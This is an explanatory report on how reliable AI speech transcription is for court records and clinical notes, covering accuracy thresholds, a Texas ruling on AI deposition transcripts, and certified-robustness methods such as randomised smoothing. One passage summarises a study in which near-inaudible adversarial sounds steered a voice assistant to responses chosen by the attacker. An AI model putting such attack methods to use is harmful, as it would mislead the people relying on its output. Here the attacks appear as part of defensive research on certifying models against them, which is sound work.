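If accuracy means the share of words that are right, a long court day of 50,000 words can contain

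0.005 × 50,000 = 250 wrong words

and still meet the requirement. That is one word in every 200. The percentage puts no limit on which words they are, so a transcript with 250 misplaced "ums" passes and so does one with a few reversed answers among them. In the dictated surgical reports that O'Kane and colleagues checked, about one error in 27 was clinically significant. If critical errors were equally common among the 250, the day's transcript would contain about nine, and getting below one would take an accuracy of about 99.95%. Courtroom speech is very different from dictated surgery, so this is only an illustration of how the arithmetic works.

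Sackman's answer doesn't cover how suppliers should count errors or who checks them. A test in Ireland shows why that matters. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that staff manually checked more than 30,000 words from courthouses across the country and found 585 errors. The Courts Service gave this as a word error rate of 2.2%, but 585 errors in more than 30,000 words is less than 1.95%. Perhaps the service counted the words differently. A gap of about a quarter of a percentage point makes little difference in the Irish system, which helps judges and staff search long recordings and requires them to check anything they rely on against the audio. The same gap could decide whether a supplier passes under a contract that allows only half a percentage point of error.

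NCRA's skills test for registered court reporters in America has a 95% threshold, according to Speechmatics, which sells a speech recogniser. The threshold applies to work on fast speech under exam conditions, not to certified transcripts, which reporters have more time to correct. It therefore isn't directly comparable to the Crown Court's figure, which looks much stricter.

The English system can fall back on the audio recording. The Ministry of Justice (2024) called it the "true and accurate record" of a hearing when advertising for transcription suppliers, who make a transcript from it when someone needs one. People unhappy with a transcript complain first to the transcriber and then to HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts, according to the government's page *Apply for a transcript of a court or tribunal hearing*.

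HMCTS has not yet settled how this will work for AI transcripts. Sackman (2026) was asked in *Criminal Proceedings* whether they would have the same evidential status as human ones in appeals, and answered that HMCTS would need to define that status and arrange human review before using them widely. In another answer that month, Sackman promised processes for finding, challenging and correcting errors, and reported "strong accuracy" in immigration tribunal tests without giving a figure. In April 2026 the government announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe, its in-house system, could meet the required standard at lower cost (*AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*).

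### In re Hughey

On December 4, 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas ruled in *In re Patrick Hughey* on a transcript that no court reporter had made or certified. As Chief Justice Blacklock recounts, Hughey had sued Reddico Construction for wrongful termination and wanted to question a company representative, Ms. Redd. Hughey's side gave notice that it would record the deposition through Skribe.ai, a litigation software company. Reddico could have brought a stenographer to take the testimony down in shorthand, but didn't. A notary administered the oath, and Hughey's lawyer recorded the session on Zoom. Skribe then used speech recognition to turn the video into text, with help from a human transcriptionist who wasn't a certified reporter.

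Ms. Redd, the company's representative, reviewed the transcript, made some corrections and certified that it was accurate and trustworthy. The company later attacked the transcript.

When Hughey arranged three more depositions by the same method, Reddico asked the trial court to stop them and to bar the first transcript. It relied mainly on a Texas statute that requires a certified shorthand reporter to report all depositions in the state, with limited exceptions. Reddico accepted that a party could use the video of a deposition, but it objected to written text from anyone who wasn't a certified reporter or on the statute's list of exceptions. It never questioned whether the first transcript was accurate.

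The trial court granted everything Reddico asked for. Its order, which the Court of Appeals of Texas (2025) quotes, cancelled the depositions set for March 27 and 28, 2025, and struck the Skribe transcript. Hughey complained that the order ruled out the video as well. The court of appeals thought Hughey read the order too broadly and refused to intervene.

The Texas Supreme Court took the case because the question kept coming up across the state and was unlikely to reach it in another way. At the October argument, the justices seemed reluctant to ban the software outright and pointed to several existing safeguards, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Seem Hesitant To Ban AI Deposition Transcripts*. They then ruled for Hughey. The state's procedural rules let a party use a written transcription of a non-stenographic recording "to the same extent" as a stenographic deposition. The court held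 that Texas law neither requires nor prohibits any particular way of transcribing such recordings, and that lawyers may choose any reliable means. ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) reports that Texas courts therefore can't impose a blanket ban on AI transcription of depositions.

A party who objects to a transcript must now show that the method or the text is unreliable, not just that software produced the transcript. The trial court can then order a certified reporter to transcribe the deposition again. Blacklock adds that a lawyer who intentionally or recklessly used a materially wrong transcript would face severe sanctions.

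The court expressly declined to decide whether Skribe's technology is reliable, so a vendor that cited the ruling as proof of accuracy would be misusing it. The court left any complaint about Ms. Redd's transcript to the trial court. Blacklock also wondered whether "A.I." accurately described the service or was just marketing.

Still, the ruling gives an uncertified transcript much of the benefit that the federal statute attaches to a reporter's certificate, because the text stands until someone shows that it is wrong. This is easier to defend for depositions than it would be for the social workers' interviews in which the audio soon disappears, because a non-stenographic deposition always starts from a recording, and an objector can check the transcript against it. But checking takes hours, and the opinion doesn't specify how many errors would make a method unreliable. One reversed answer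 would surely justify correcting that answer, but later cases will have to settle whether it would discredit the other 200 pages. The threat of sanctions doesn't help with honest mistakes either. If a "not" disappears and neither the lawyers nor the witness notice, nobody will object, even though the transcript is wrong, and there is no reckless conduct to sanction.

The Texas rule, in the version published by South Texas College of Law as *Rule 203.2. Certification* (1998), requires the deposition officer to swear that the transcript "or nonstenographic recording" is a true record. A notary who watched the deposition can honestly swear that about a video. Errors enter later, when software turns the video into text, and the notary's oath doesn't cover that step.

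### Court reporters and cheaper transcripts

The Texas and national court reporters' associations filed briefs in *Hughey*, as did several transcription companies. Reporters have a commercial interest in the outcome, but there is also a serious case for using them. A reporter in the room can ask a mumbling witness to repeat an answer or stop two lawyers from talking at once, which no later check of the recording can do. NCRA's *COPE* guidelines describe the realtime reporter as normally the officer who creates the verbatim record, and advise reporters to make that role clear to everyone before they start.

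The argument also rests on independence. Reporters in federal courts swear an oath, and the sample wording in the U.S. Courts guide is to report "faithfully, impartially, and truly". Rule 28 bars people with a stake in the case from serving as the officer. Skribe made its transcript for the lawyer on one side. Nobody suggested that it favoured Hughey, and a recogniser has no stake in the outcome. But people correct its output, and a lawyer who reads the draft first is more likely to notice the errors that hurt the client.

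But court transcripts can be expensive. In a 2026 House of Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, members of Parliament described what people had to pay for transcripts of their own cases. Suppliers charge per 72-word block, and each has its own group of courts, so buyers can't shop around. One rape victim, whose psychiatrist had suggested that reading the transcript might help, was quoted £7,500. The uncle of a murdered man faced a fee of £22,000. More than 200,000 people had signed the petition for free transcripts behind the debate. The government has confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Law Reporting* that a transcript of a full trial can cost £25,000 or more.

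For people in this position, the alternative to an imperfect AI transcript is often no transcript. Some hearings were never recorded. Another member told the House that Charlotte Meijer, who campaigns for free transcripts, will never have one of her own case because the magistrates' court didn't record it. Westminster Brief also reproduces this exchange. Sackman, replying for the government, called AI a potential "game changer" but insisted that transcripts must be accurate and that someone must remove details that could identify protected people. The second condition is easy to overlook because a completely accurate transcript can still break the law by naming a child.

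Courts and lawyers have begun to use recordings and AI informally. *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings* (Rose, 2026) reports that a Crown Court allowed six barristers to record a case instead of taking notes by hand, and acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. In the United States, the National Center for State Courts, which supports the state court systems, has studied the benefits and risks of AI transcription. *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (Williamsburg Independent, 2026) describes the technology as promising for courts that want to make transcripts more widely available.

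A victim who wants to understand a trial doesn't need the same document as an appeal court that has to decide what a witness said, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. A cheap, clearly marked draft would do for the victim, as long as the court can still get a certified version of the passages in dispute. That only works if the recording survives. Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, asked for this safeguard in comments to New Law Journal on the government's plans.

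### The clinician's signature

US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have the person responsible for each service authenticate the entry in the patient's record. Medicare's manual for claims reviewers treats a clinician's signature as affirming that the note adequately documents the care provided. Human scribes don't have to sign. Medicare's advice to clinicians extends this approach to AI scribes, so the clinician signs and doesn't need to record who or what wrote the text. In the UK, the General Medical Council requires doctors to keep records that are clear, accurate and made at the time.

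None of these is a declaration about the patient's exact words. "Denies chest pain" can be a good entry for a patient who only said "uh-uh". A clinician also knows things that a court reporter doesn't, such as which drug was in the treatment plan, and can correct a mistaken "hydroxyzine" without hearing the recording. This knowledge is most useful for checking the clinician's own decisions, and less so for checking what the patient said about when the pain began or how many tablets they took, because the clinician has only memory to compare with a note that looks finished.

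Clinicians aren't neutral, either, because if treatment goes wrong, the note becomes evidence about the person who signed it. Rule 28 is meant to keep that kind of interest out of depositions. The signature covers the whole note, and a later reader can't tell whether the doctor checked every line or clicked "approve" between patients.

Having a doctor review each note does at least identify someone to answer for mistakes. A patient who gets the wrong dose because of a transcription error will normally bring a claim against the clinician or the hospital. Whether either of them can recover the money from the software company depends on the contract and on product liability law. A company that sells scribe software can therefore advertise that a doctor reviews every note while leaving most of the responsibility for errors with the doctor.

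### When transcription software is a medical device

A regulator may examine the software itself if it counts as a medical device. Whether it counts depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, and much less on how dangerous a wrong word would be.

In 2016, the US Congress excluded several kinds of health software from the legal definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that stores, transfers, displays or converts the format of patient records, as long as health professionals create or review the records and the software isn't meant to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. Ordinary dictation fits this exclusion fairly well. An ambient scribe fits less well because it chooses what goes into the note, but developers generally sell scribes as documentation aids rather than devices. To remain excluded, a scribe that also suggests a diagnosis or prescription has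 to meet separate conditions for decision-support software, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for each suggestion. Hospitals can use a scribe that stays within the exclusions without the Food and Drug Administration having reviewed its accuracy.

NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribing sets a different boundary for what counts as a medical device. A product that only produces a transcript, which a qualified user can easily verify, is probably not a medical device. One that uses generative AI to process the transcript further, for instance by summarising it, probably is. In a follow-up letter, NHS England made class I, the lowest-risk class, the minimum for products that summarise. This division makes sense because a language model can add a referral that nobody made when it writes the summary. But a user can easily verify a transcript only with the audio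 or a good memory of the conversation, and nothing in a transcript that says "two days" of pain instead of "two hours" would alert the user to check it.

Class I status is also a fairly low hurdle, because the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the requirements and registers it with the UK regulator, normally without an outside body examining it first. NHS England's clinical safety standards require more relevant evidence. Both the manufacturer and the organisation using the product must keep a log of hazards and what they have done about each one. A wrong drug name in a signed note would clearly belong in that log, so this requirement is the closest these device and safety rules come to dealing directly with critical errors.

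The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Under EU guidance, it doesn't cover programs that only store, transmit or search data. Plain dictation will usually fall outside it too, because its purpose is to produce text. Scribe software that picks out symptoms or drafts a treatment plan is harder to classify. If it counts as a medical device and its output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it belongs in class IIa or higher, and an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it before sale. The same software could need no review in the United States, a self-declaration in Britain and an outside assessment in the EU.

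Even the EU assessment covers the product as a whole. It can give a hospital good reason to think that the maker tested the scribe sensibly and has a process for handling complaints, but it doesn't certify any of the notes the scribe later writes. Approval by a public buyer can mean even less, since the accuracy of the notes counted for very little when Ontario chose its scribes.

### Evidence about particular words

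None of these legal or medical regimes requires evidence that a particular word or sentence is right before someone relies on it. The reporter certifies a whole deposition, the doctor signs a whole note, and the Crown Court's percentage covers all the words together. Individual words get attention only after someone doubts them. A witness lists changes to particular answers, and an objector in Texas would presumably bring the court a list of sentences that don't match the video.

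Human transcribers have long written "(inaudible)" for words they can't hear. The certificate at the end of the transcript doesn't cover what the witness said there, and the reader knows where to check the recording. The recogniser that Harrington and colleagues tested instead supplied words for most of the passages that trained listeners couldn't make out. A buyer could insist that software flag such passages, but the 99.5% requirement gives a supplier no clear reason to do so, because it treats a wrong word the same whether or not the transcript flags it as doubtful.

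## Certificates that small changes in the sound leave the output unchanged

A stability certificate covers the output for one recording. Unlike a percentage in a contract, it distinguishes a drug name that the recogniser only narrowly selected from one that it would have produced in almost any conditions.

To define one exactly, let x be the recording as a list of numbers (samples), f(x) the recogniser's output, and δ (delta) a perturbation, which adds some amount to each sample. A stability certificate with certified radius R means that

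f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ whose size is at most R.

Researchers mainly measure the size of δ as either the largest change to any single sample or the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a faint hiss changes each of the 160,000 samples in a ten-second recording by 0.0001, on a scale where the loudest possible sound reaches 1. The largest change is 0.0001 and the total change is 0.0001 × √160,000 = 0.04. A click that changes one sample by 0.04 has the same total change, but its largest change is 400 times as big. Readers therefore learn very little from a radius unless they know which measure it uses.

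*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, defines a certificate by comparing the output with the known right answer. This works for benchmark recordings, but a hospital has no right answer to compare with, so it could only establish that the output stays the same, even if that output is wrong. The survey also separates deterministic methods, which never certify an unstable output, from probabilistic ones, which may do so with a small stated probability, such as 0.1%. With most methods, a failure to certify doesn't prove that the output is unstable, because the method may be too crude to certify a stable one.

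Ordinary testing can't establish a claim about every perturbation, because there are too many to try. If each of the 160,000 samples in ten seconds of audio could move up one step, move down one step or stay put, there would be 3^160,000 versions, a number with more than 76,000 digits. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) makes a similar point about text models. In the worst case, a checker that can only feed in inputs and look at the outputs has to try every input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with length. Exact verification avoids this by analysing the network's internal calculations, and randomised smoothing does so by certifying a modified recogniser.

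### Exact verification

A verifier starts with a range for each input number instead of a single value. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each later quantity could take. If the chosen output's score stays above every other output's score throughout these ranges, no perturbation within the starting ranges can change the output. The proof involves no random sampling, but the calculated ranges can be wider than necessary.

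*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method bounds y₁ and y₂ each between −2 and 2, and therefore bounds z between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so z = 2x₁, which can only lie between −2 and 2. The simple method's range is too wide because it doesn't account for the fact that y₁ and y₂ can't both reach their maximum at once.

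Suppose a recogniser's score for "hydralazine" exceeds its score for "hydroxyzine" by z + 3. The true lead is always at least 1, so the output doesn't change. The simple method shows only that the lead is at least −1, so it can't certify this. CROWN, a more precise method, expresses the bounds as formulas in the original inputs and finds the correct range for z, but it needs more computation and memory. When CROWN's bounds are too wide, a verifier can split the starting range into pieces and check each one separately. This eventually gives a definite answer for many networks, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

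### The first verified speech classifiers

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied exact verification to recordings of single spoken words in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks were LSTMs, which were then common in speech software and process sound one time slice at a time, carrying a memory forward. The verifier began with the waveform, so it also had to track the ranges of possible values through the calculation of sound features. This calculation involves squares and logarithms, and a loose lower bound on a square can fall below zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

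Ryou and colleagues designed more precise bounds that avoid this. On spoken digits, with perturbations 80 decibels quieter than the speech, one version of the verifier certified 70% of the recordings. It certified only 20% when the researchers replaced the new bounds in the feature calculation with plain ranges.

The networks were tiny by today's standards. The one for digits had two LSTM layers with 32 units each and got 83.6% of the digits right. A slightly larger network chose among 35 words with 80% accuracy. Of the recordings this larger network classified correctly, the verifier certified 75% at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. The 46% is probably about 37% of all recordings.

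The decibel figures give the largest change to any sample relative to the loudest sample in the speech, and every 20 decibels is a factor of ten. A perturbation at −100 decibels can therefore change each sample by at most 1/100,000 of the loudest one. An ordinary 16-bit audio file can't store such a change, because its smallest step is 1/32,768 of the maximum level. Ryou and colleagues had shown that exact verification could work on speech, but certificates of this size would give a court or clinic almost no practical protection.

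### Why large recognisers remain out of reach

Longer inputs make the bounds looser. Ryou and colleagues also tested LSTMs on images of handwritten digits cut into slices. The verifier certified 91% of the images with four slices and 63% with seven, because the imprecision builds up from one slice to the next. By comparison, Whisper computes 3,000 columns of sound features for every 30 seconds of audio. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) used a different kind of bound, but again for networks that choose a single label.

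Extra layers have a similar effect. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for some intermediate steps and compared the final bounds with those from CROWN alone. The difference was negligible for a network with two layers of 256 neurons, about 4 to 6 with four layers, and more than 700 with six. CROWN gives tighter bounds but must keep large tables of numbers in memory. A single very wide layer in their tests needed about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier had stored any bounds.

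The problem is also hard in theory. Finding the exact answer is NP-complete for a common type of network, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Even for approximate answers, Li and colleagues point to a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the true radius. Training could make a recogniser easier to verify by limiting how sharply its output can respond to its input, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that limiting a whole model this way reduces accuracy and yields certificates too weak to justify the loss.

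Verification tools are improving. *Veriphi* (2026) verified a model with 105.8 million parameters that assigns equipment to flights for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. It certified 4 of 10 sampled problems, in an average of 2.6 seconds each. The largest Whisper model has roughly 15 times as many parameters and takes in 384,000 numbers for 30 seconds of sound, compared with 23,840 for the Airbus model. Whisper also generates text piece by piece, so a change in one word can affect everything after it. Nobody appears to have verified a recogniser of this size. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe neural network verification in general as an open problem.

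Even a finished proof may apply to an idealised network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the network as a mathematical function from the rounded arithmetic that a computer performs. Other tools check the program itself, including its rounding, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the limit of what they can handle.

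### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't need access to the recogniser's internals, so it can work with a model of any size. It certifies a modified system that makes many copies of the recording, adds random noise to each, runs the recogniser on every copy and outputs the most common result. The certificate doesn't cover a product that runs the recogniser once on the original recording, as most do.

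The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ (sigma). Each sample in each copy then gets its own random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the recogniser on a small batch of noisy copies, often 100, and take the most common output as the candidate, A.
3. Run it on a much larger batch of new copies, such as 10,000, and count how often A comes out.
4. Use this count to calculate a cautious lower limit for the true probability of A under such noise. If the limit isn't above one half, abstain.
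5. Convert the limit into a certified radius.

The formula for the last step is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, measured as total change. p_A is a lower limit for the probability of A, and p_B is an upper limit for the probability of the next most common output. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. Many researchers set p_B to 1 − p_A, which shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

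Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, credit the result to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The result applies to the true probabilities, which nobody can observe directly, so *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, states it with confidence limits, as in step 4. With the usual settings, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the lower limit is too high and the certified guarantee is too strong.

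The formula comes from geometry. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original recording, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that A must keep its majority. In the worst case, where the smallest possible shift ends that majority, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates A from every other output. If 99% of the cloud lies on A's side, the boundary is 2.33σ from the centre, so the cloud has to move that far before A's share drops to half.

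### The size of a certified radius

Take σ = 0.01, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then

R = 0.005 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.023

The allowance of 0.023 applies to the whole waveform. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contains 160,000 samples, so a change spread evenly over them can move each one by only 0.023/√160,000, or about 0.00006. If the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, that is roughly 65 decibels below the speech. A change concentrated in fewer samples can be louder.

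| Where the change falls | Samples | Allowed change per sample | Level compared with the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole ten seconds | 160,000 | 0.00006 | −65 dB |
| One quarter-second word | 4,000 | 0.0004 | −49 dB |
| Ten milliseconds | 160 | 0.002 | −35 dB |
| A single sample | 1 | 0.023 | −13 dB |

Such a certificate would cover the rounding from saving the recording as a 16-bit file, which changes the sound by a total of about 0.0035. It wouldn't cover office hum or a person talking in the background.

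The noise in the test is much louder than the changes the certificate covers. It moves each sample by about 0.01, which is only 20 decibels below the speech, and its total size is about 0.01 × 400 = 4, or 172 times the certified radius. The recogniser has to give the same output for nearly all of these noisy copies, yet the resulting guarantee covers only tiny changes. This is because the guarantee has to hold even for a perturbation that points straight at the nearest wrong output, while random noise spreads its energy over 160,000 directions and hardly any of it points that way.

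A recogniser may therefore work well in ordinary noise far outside its certified radius. Korzh and colleagues found that their speaker identification models resisted the attacks they tried much better than the certificates guaranteed. They warn that a stronger attack could narrow this gap.

### The cost in repeated runs

A larger σ gives a larger radius as long as the recogniser keeps producing the same output, but enough noise eventually makes it fail. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small network that sorted one-second recordings into 12 classes of keyword. When they raised σ from 0.0025 to 0.02, the median radius grew eightfold, from 0.008 to 0.064, while the share of clips with a correct output and a radius above zero barely fell, from 92.25% to 92.10%. But telling keywords apart is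 much easier than transcribing conversation, and on environmental sounds the same increase in σ lowered the share from 68.70% to 65.53%.

The number of runs also limits the radius. Even if all n runs return A, its probability may be below 100%. With a 0.1% chance of error, the highest possible value of p_A is 0.001^(1/n). The table shows the resulting limit on the radius and how much audio the recogniser has to process to certify a ten-second recording.

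| Runs, all with the same output | Largest possible radius | Audio to process |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 278 hours |

Using a hundred times as much computing increases the certified radius by only about 55%. Every median radius that Park and colleagues report is the largest that 10,000 runs can certify, so at least half of the clips gave the same output in every run. For those clips, the test settings limited the radius, and the network's true radius might be larger.

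Park and colleagues used 10,100 runs for each clip, including the first batch of 100. At that rate, certifying a one-hour hearing in ten-second pieces would mean processing 10,100 hours of audio. A recogniser that works 100 times faster than people speak would need about 101 hours on one machine. Sharing the runs among many machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the cost. For a single disputed ten-second passage, one machine would need about 17 minutes, and a court could easily wait that long. Korzh and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 noisy copies of a three-second recording, and their certificates took about 30 seconds to compute with one model and 120 seconds with another.

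Korzh and colleagues also point out that a certificate holds for only one recording, so a new recording of the same speaker needs its own. Their task and Park's each have a short list of possible answers, so thousands of runs can easily produce the same one. Full sentences rarely come out identical that many times, and certifying words or sentences takes additional methods.

### What the noise is added to

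Two certificates with the same radius can cover very different changes. At σ = 0.0025, Park and colleagues got a median radius of 0.007996 for both keywords and environmental sounds. That radius was 84 decibels below the sound itself for keywords and 91 decibels below it for environmental sounds. One would expect this 7-decibel difference because the keyword clips lasted one second and the environmental clips five, so the same total allowance was spread over five times as many samples.

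Volume matters in the same way. If a developer multiplies a recording's amplitude by ten before the test and gets the same radius, the largest change the certificate covers is 20 decibels quieter relative to the speech. To compare two products, a buyer therefore needs the radius in decibels below the speech and the length of the recordings.

A developer can also add the noise later, to the sound features that the recogniser computes from the waveform. The formula still works, but R now measures changes to the features. There is no simple way to convert R into a change in the sound, because the features are logarithms of energy. Adding one unit of energy increases the natural logarithm by 0.69 in a nearly silent frequency band (from 1 to 2 units), but by only 0.001 in a loud one (from 1,000 to 1,001). A feature certificate may therefore allow large changes in loud speech and hardly any in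 a pause.

On environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, adding noise to the features gave certificates for 68.42% of clips, compared with 65.53% when the noise was added to the waveform. These percentages alone are not enough to choose between the methods, because the two certificates guarantee different things. For evidence in court, a waveform certificate is the more natural choice, since the court keeps the waveform and the parties might accuse each other of altering it.

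Processing the audio after adding noise also affects the certificates. When Park and colleagues clipped every noisy sample to between −1 and 1, the share of certified keyword clips fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. Their figures imply that they had scaled the recordings to an average level of about 1, so clipping removed much of the speech. The certificates were still valid, but they applied to the network combined with clipping and wouldn't cover a product without that step.

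The same problem could easily arise with a commercial recogniser that adjusts the volume or uses a voice activity detector to discard apparent silence before transcribing. If the developer adds the noise after these steps, the certificate doesn't cover them. A slight change in the original sound could then cause the detector to drop a quiet "no", even though the certificate is valid for the rest of the process.

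### Certified changes and real attacks

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, compared a certificate with deliberate attacks on a much larger system, a 7-billion-parameter voice assistant that listens and speaks at the same time. Like a recogniser, the assistant takes in speech through an encoder that an attacker can try to mislead, though it isn't a transcription product. The attackers knew everything about the system and added sounds designed to make it give a response they had chosen.

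The study measured the level of these sounds relative to the masking threshold, below which the speech hides an added sound from human listeners. At 0 decibels, the added sound is on the edge of being audible. The attacks ranged from −20 to 0 decibels, and those at 0 decibels succeeded against the undefended assistant in 91.7% of trials.

Shamsaie and Modarressi then trained the assistant with carefully shaped noise, which cut the success rate to 8.3%. For the certificate, they added noise to the same trained model's internal representation of the sound and combined 1,000 runs. At a radius of 0.5, this certified 47.0% of the assistant's choices among nine kinds of response. The number of runs capped the radius at 0.616.

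Converted to a change in the sound, the certified budget is about −26 decibels. This is 6 decibels below the weakest attack in the study, so the certificate covers none of the attacks. (The figure isn't comparable with the −65 decibels in the worked example, which is relative to the speech itself.) The −26 is partly an estimate because the proof applies only to the internal representation. The conversion to sound depends on how strongly the encoder reacts to changes in the waveform, which the researchers measured on sample recordings but didn't prove.

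More runs wouldn't close the gap. Even if 100,000 runs all agreed, the budget would rise by about 4 decibels, to roughly −22, and the test would take 100 times as much computing. A higher σ would help more, but it would also make speech harder for the assistant to understand.

The everyday version of the trained assistant runs once, with no added noise. In the attack tests, the attackers' success rate stayed below 9% at every level they tried. But this version has no certificate, so nobody can rule out a better attack. The certified version's proof covers only changes too quiet for anyone to hear.

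## Certificates for single words and whole sentences

A keyword detector and the voice assistant with its nine kinds of response both choose from a short list. So does a recogniser when it first detects which language someone is speaking, a step that *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) tries to make reliable for accented speakers. But a transcript can be any sequence of words of any length. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives rough figures for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text and an answer 100 pieces long allow 50,000^100 different answers, a number with 470 digits.

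### Why whole sentences rarely repeat

Randomised smoothing can certify an output only if more than half of the noisy runs produce it. Whole sentences often fail this condition even when each word is fairly reliable. If each word is unchanged in 98% of runs, independently of the others, an 11-word sentence is unchanged in 0.98^11 = 80% of them. A 35-word sentence is unchanged in only 49%, so the method has to abstain.

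Olivier and Raj (2021) took the first step from certifying labels to certifying transcripts in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. They found that 100 noisy runs on one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, which makes a vote among whole transcripts useless because each gets only one vote.

Comparing the runs position by position doesn't help much either. In the doctor's sentence from earlier ("Start hydralazine twenty-five milligrams three times a day, no known allergies"), a noisy run might drop "Start", which moves every later word up one place. The run then differs from the original in all 11 places, although it contains only one error.

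Recognisers that generate text piece by piece add another difficulty, because each piece depends on the ones before it. Ghitu and Wicker study this problem in text models, where the threat is tampered training data rather than altered sound. A certificate for the fifth piece of an answer normally assumes that the first four stay the same, so it no longer holds if the attacker can change one of them. Important details also tend to span several pieces. In their example, a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 grams of a chemical must not become 2.2 grams, and the model probably writes "2.3g" as four separate pieces.

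Running the whole speech recognition process again on each noisy copy accounts for the dependence of later words on earlier text. Each run generates its own sentence from the beginning, so the output already includes any effect of an early mistake on later words. The remaining problem is finding a useful way to compare sentences that differ.

### Voting word by word

Olivier and Raj did this with ROVER, a method speech researchers originally used to combine the outputs of different recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts so that matching words share a slot, leaves a blank where a transcript has no word, and takes a vote in each slot. The table shows how this could work for the end of the doctor's sentence, with five invented runs.

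| Run | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Slot 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | three | times | a | day | no | known | allergy |
| B | three | times | a | day | (blank) | known | allergies |
| C | three | times | per | day | no | known | allergies |
| D | free | times | a | day | no | known | allergies |
| E | three | times | a | day | no | own | allergies |
| Vote | three | times | a | day | no | known | allergies |

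Voting corrects errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that most runs share. Each of the five transcripts contains an error, but the errors fall in different slots, so the vote removes them all. If three of the runs had dropped the "no", the blank would have won slot 5 and the final transcript would have wrongly listed the patient as having allergies.

It also depends on the alignment, and the same words can be aligned in several equally good ways, as in Borgholt and colleagues' example. The choice of alignment is most likely to matter where several words change at once, which is also where a reader most needs the vote to be right.

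Olivier and Raj combined voting with speech enhancement, which filters some of the noise back out before recognition. They then attacked this system with methods adapted to its defences. Their strongest version withstood every attack that used inaudible noise, but these tests don't certify that it would withstand other such attacks. They also worked out what proving something about a transcript would require.

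### Staying within a distance of a sentence

Their guarantee is that the output stays within a distance k of a target sentence, rather than exactly the same. The distance can be the word error rate, measured against the target instead of a reference transcript. In a laboratory test, the target can be the correct transcript. In a hospital, nobody has the correct transcript, so the target has to be a sentence that the system has proposed.

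Choosing k turns each noisy run into a yes-or-no question, since its transcript either lies within k of the target or doesn't. The number of possible transcripts no longer matters, because there are now only two outcomes. If p is a lower limit for the probability of "yes", and p is above one half, the smoothing formula from the previous section gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For any perturbation whose total size is below R, more than half of the noisy runs will still be within k of the target.

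Allowing one wrong word makes the radius much larger. Suppose each of the 11 words in the doctor's sentence appears correctly in 95% of noisy runs, again independently. The exact sentence then appears in 57% of runs, which gives a radius of 0.17σ. A sentence with at most one wrong word appears in 90% of runs, which gives a radius of about 1.27σ, more than seven times as large.

The price is that the one wrong word can be any word. With k = 0.1, the number of errors the guarantee permits is at most

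0.1 × 11 = 1.1

so it permits one. "Hydroxyzine" for "hydralazine" has a distance of 1/11 = 0.091 from the target and is within the limit. So is the version that loses the "no", and so is the harmless "three times per day". With k = 0.09 the limit is 0.99 errors, which means none at all, and the certificate again requires exact repetition. For a sentence of this length there is no value of k that allows the harmless error but not the two critical ones. In a 100-word passage, k = 0.1 would permit ten wrong words.

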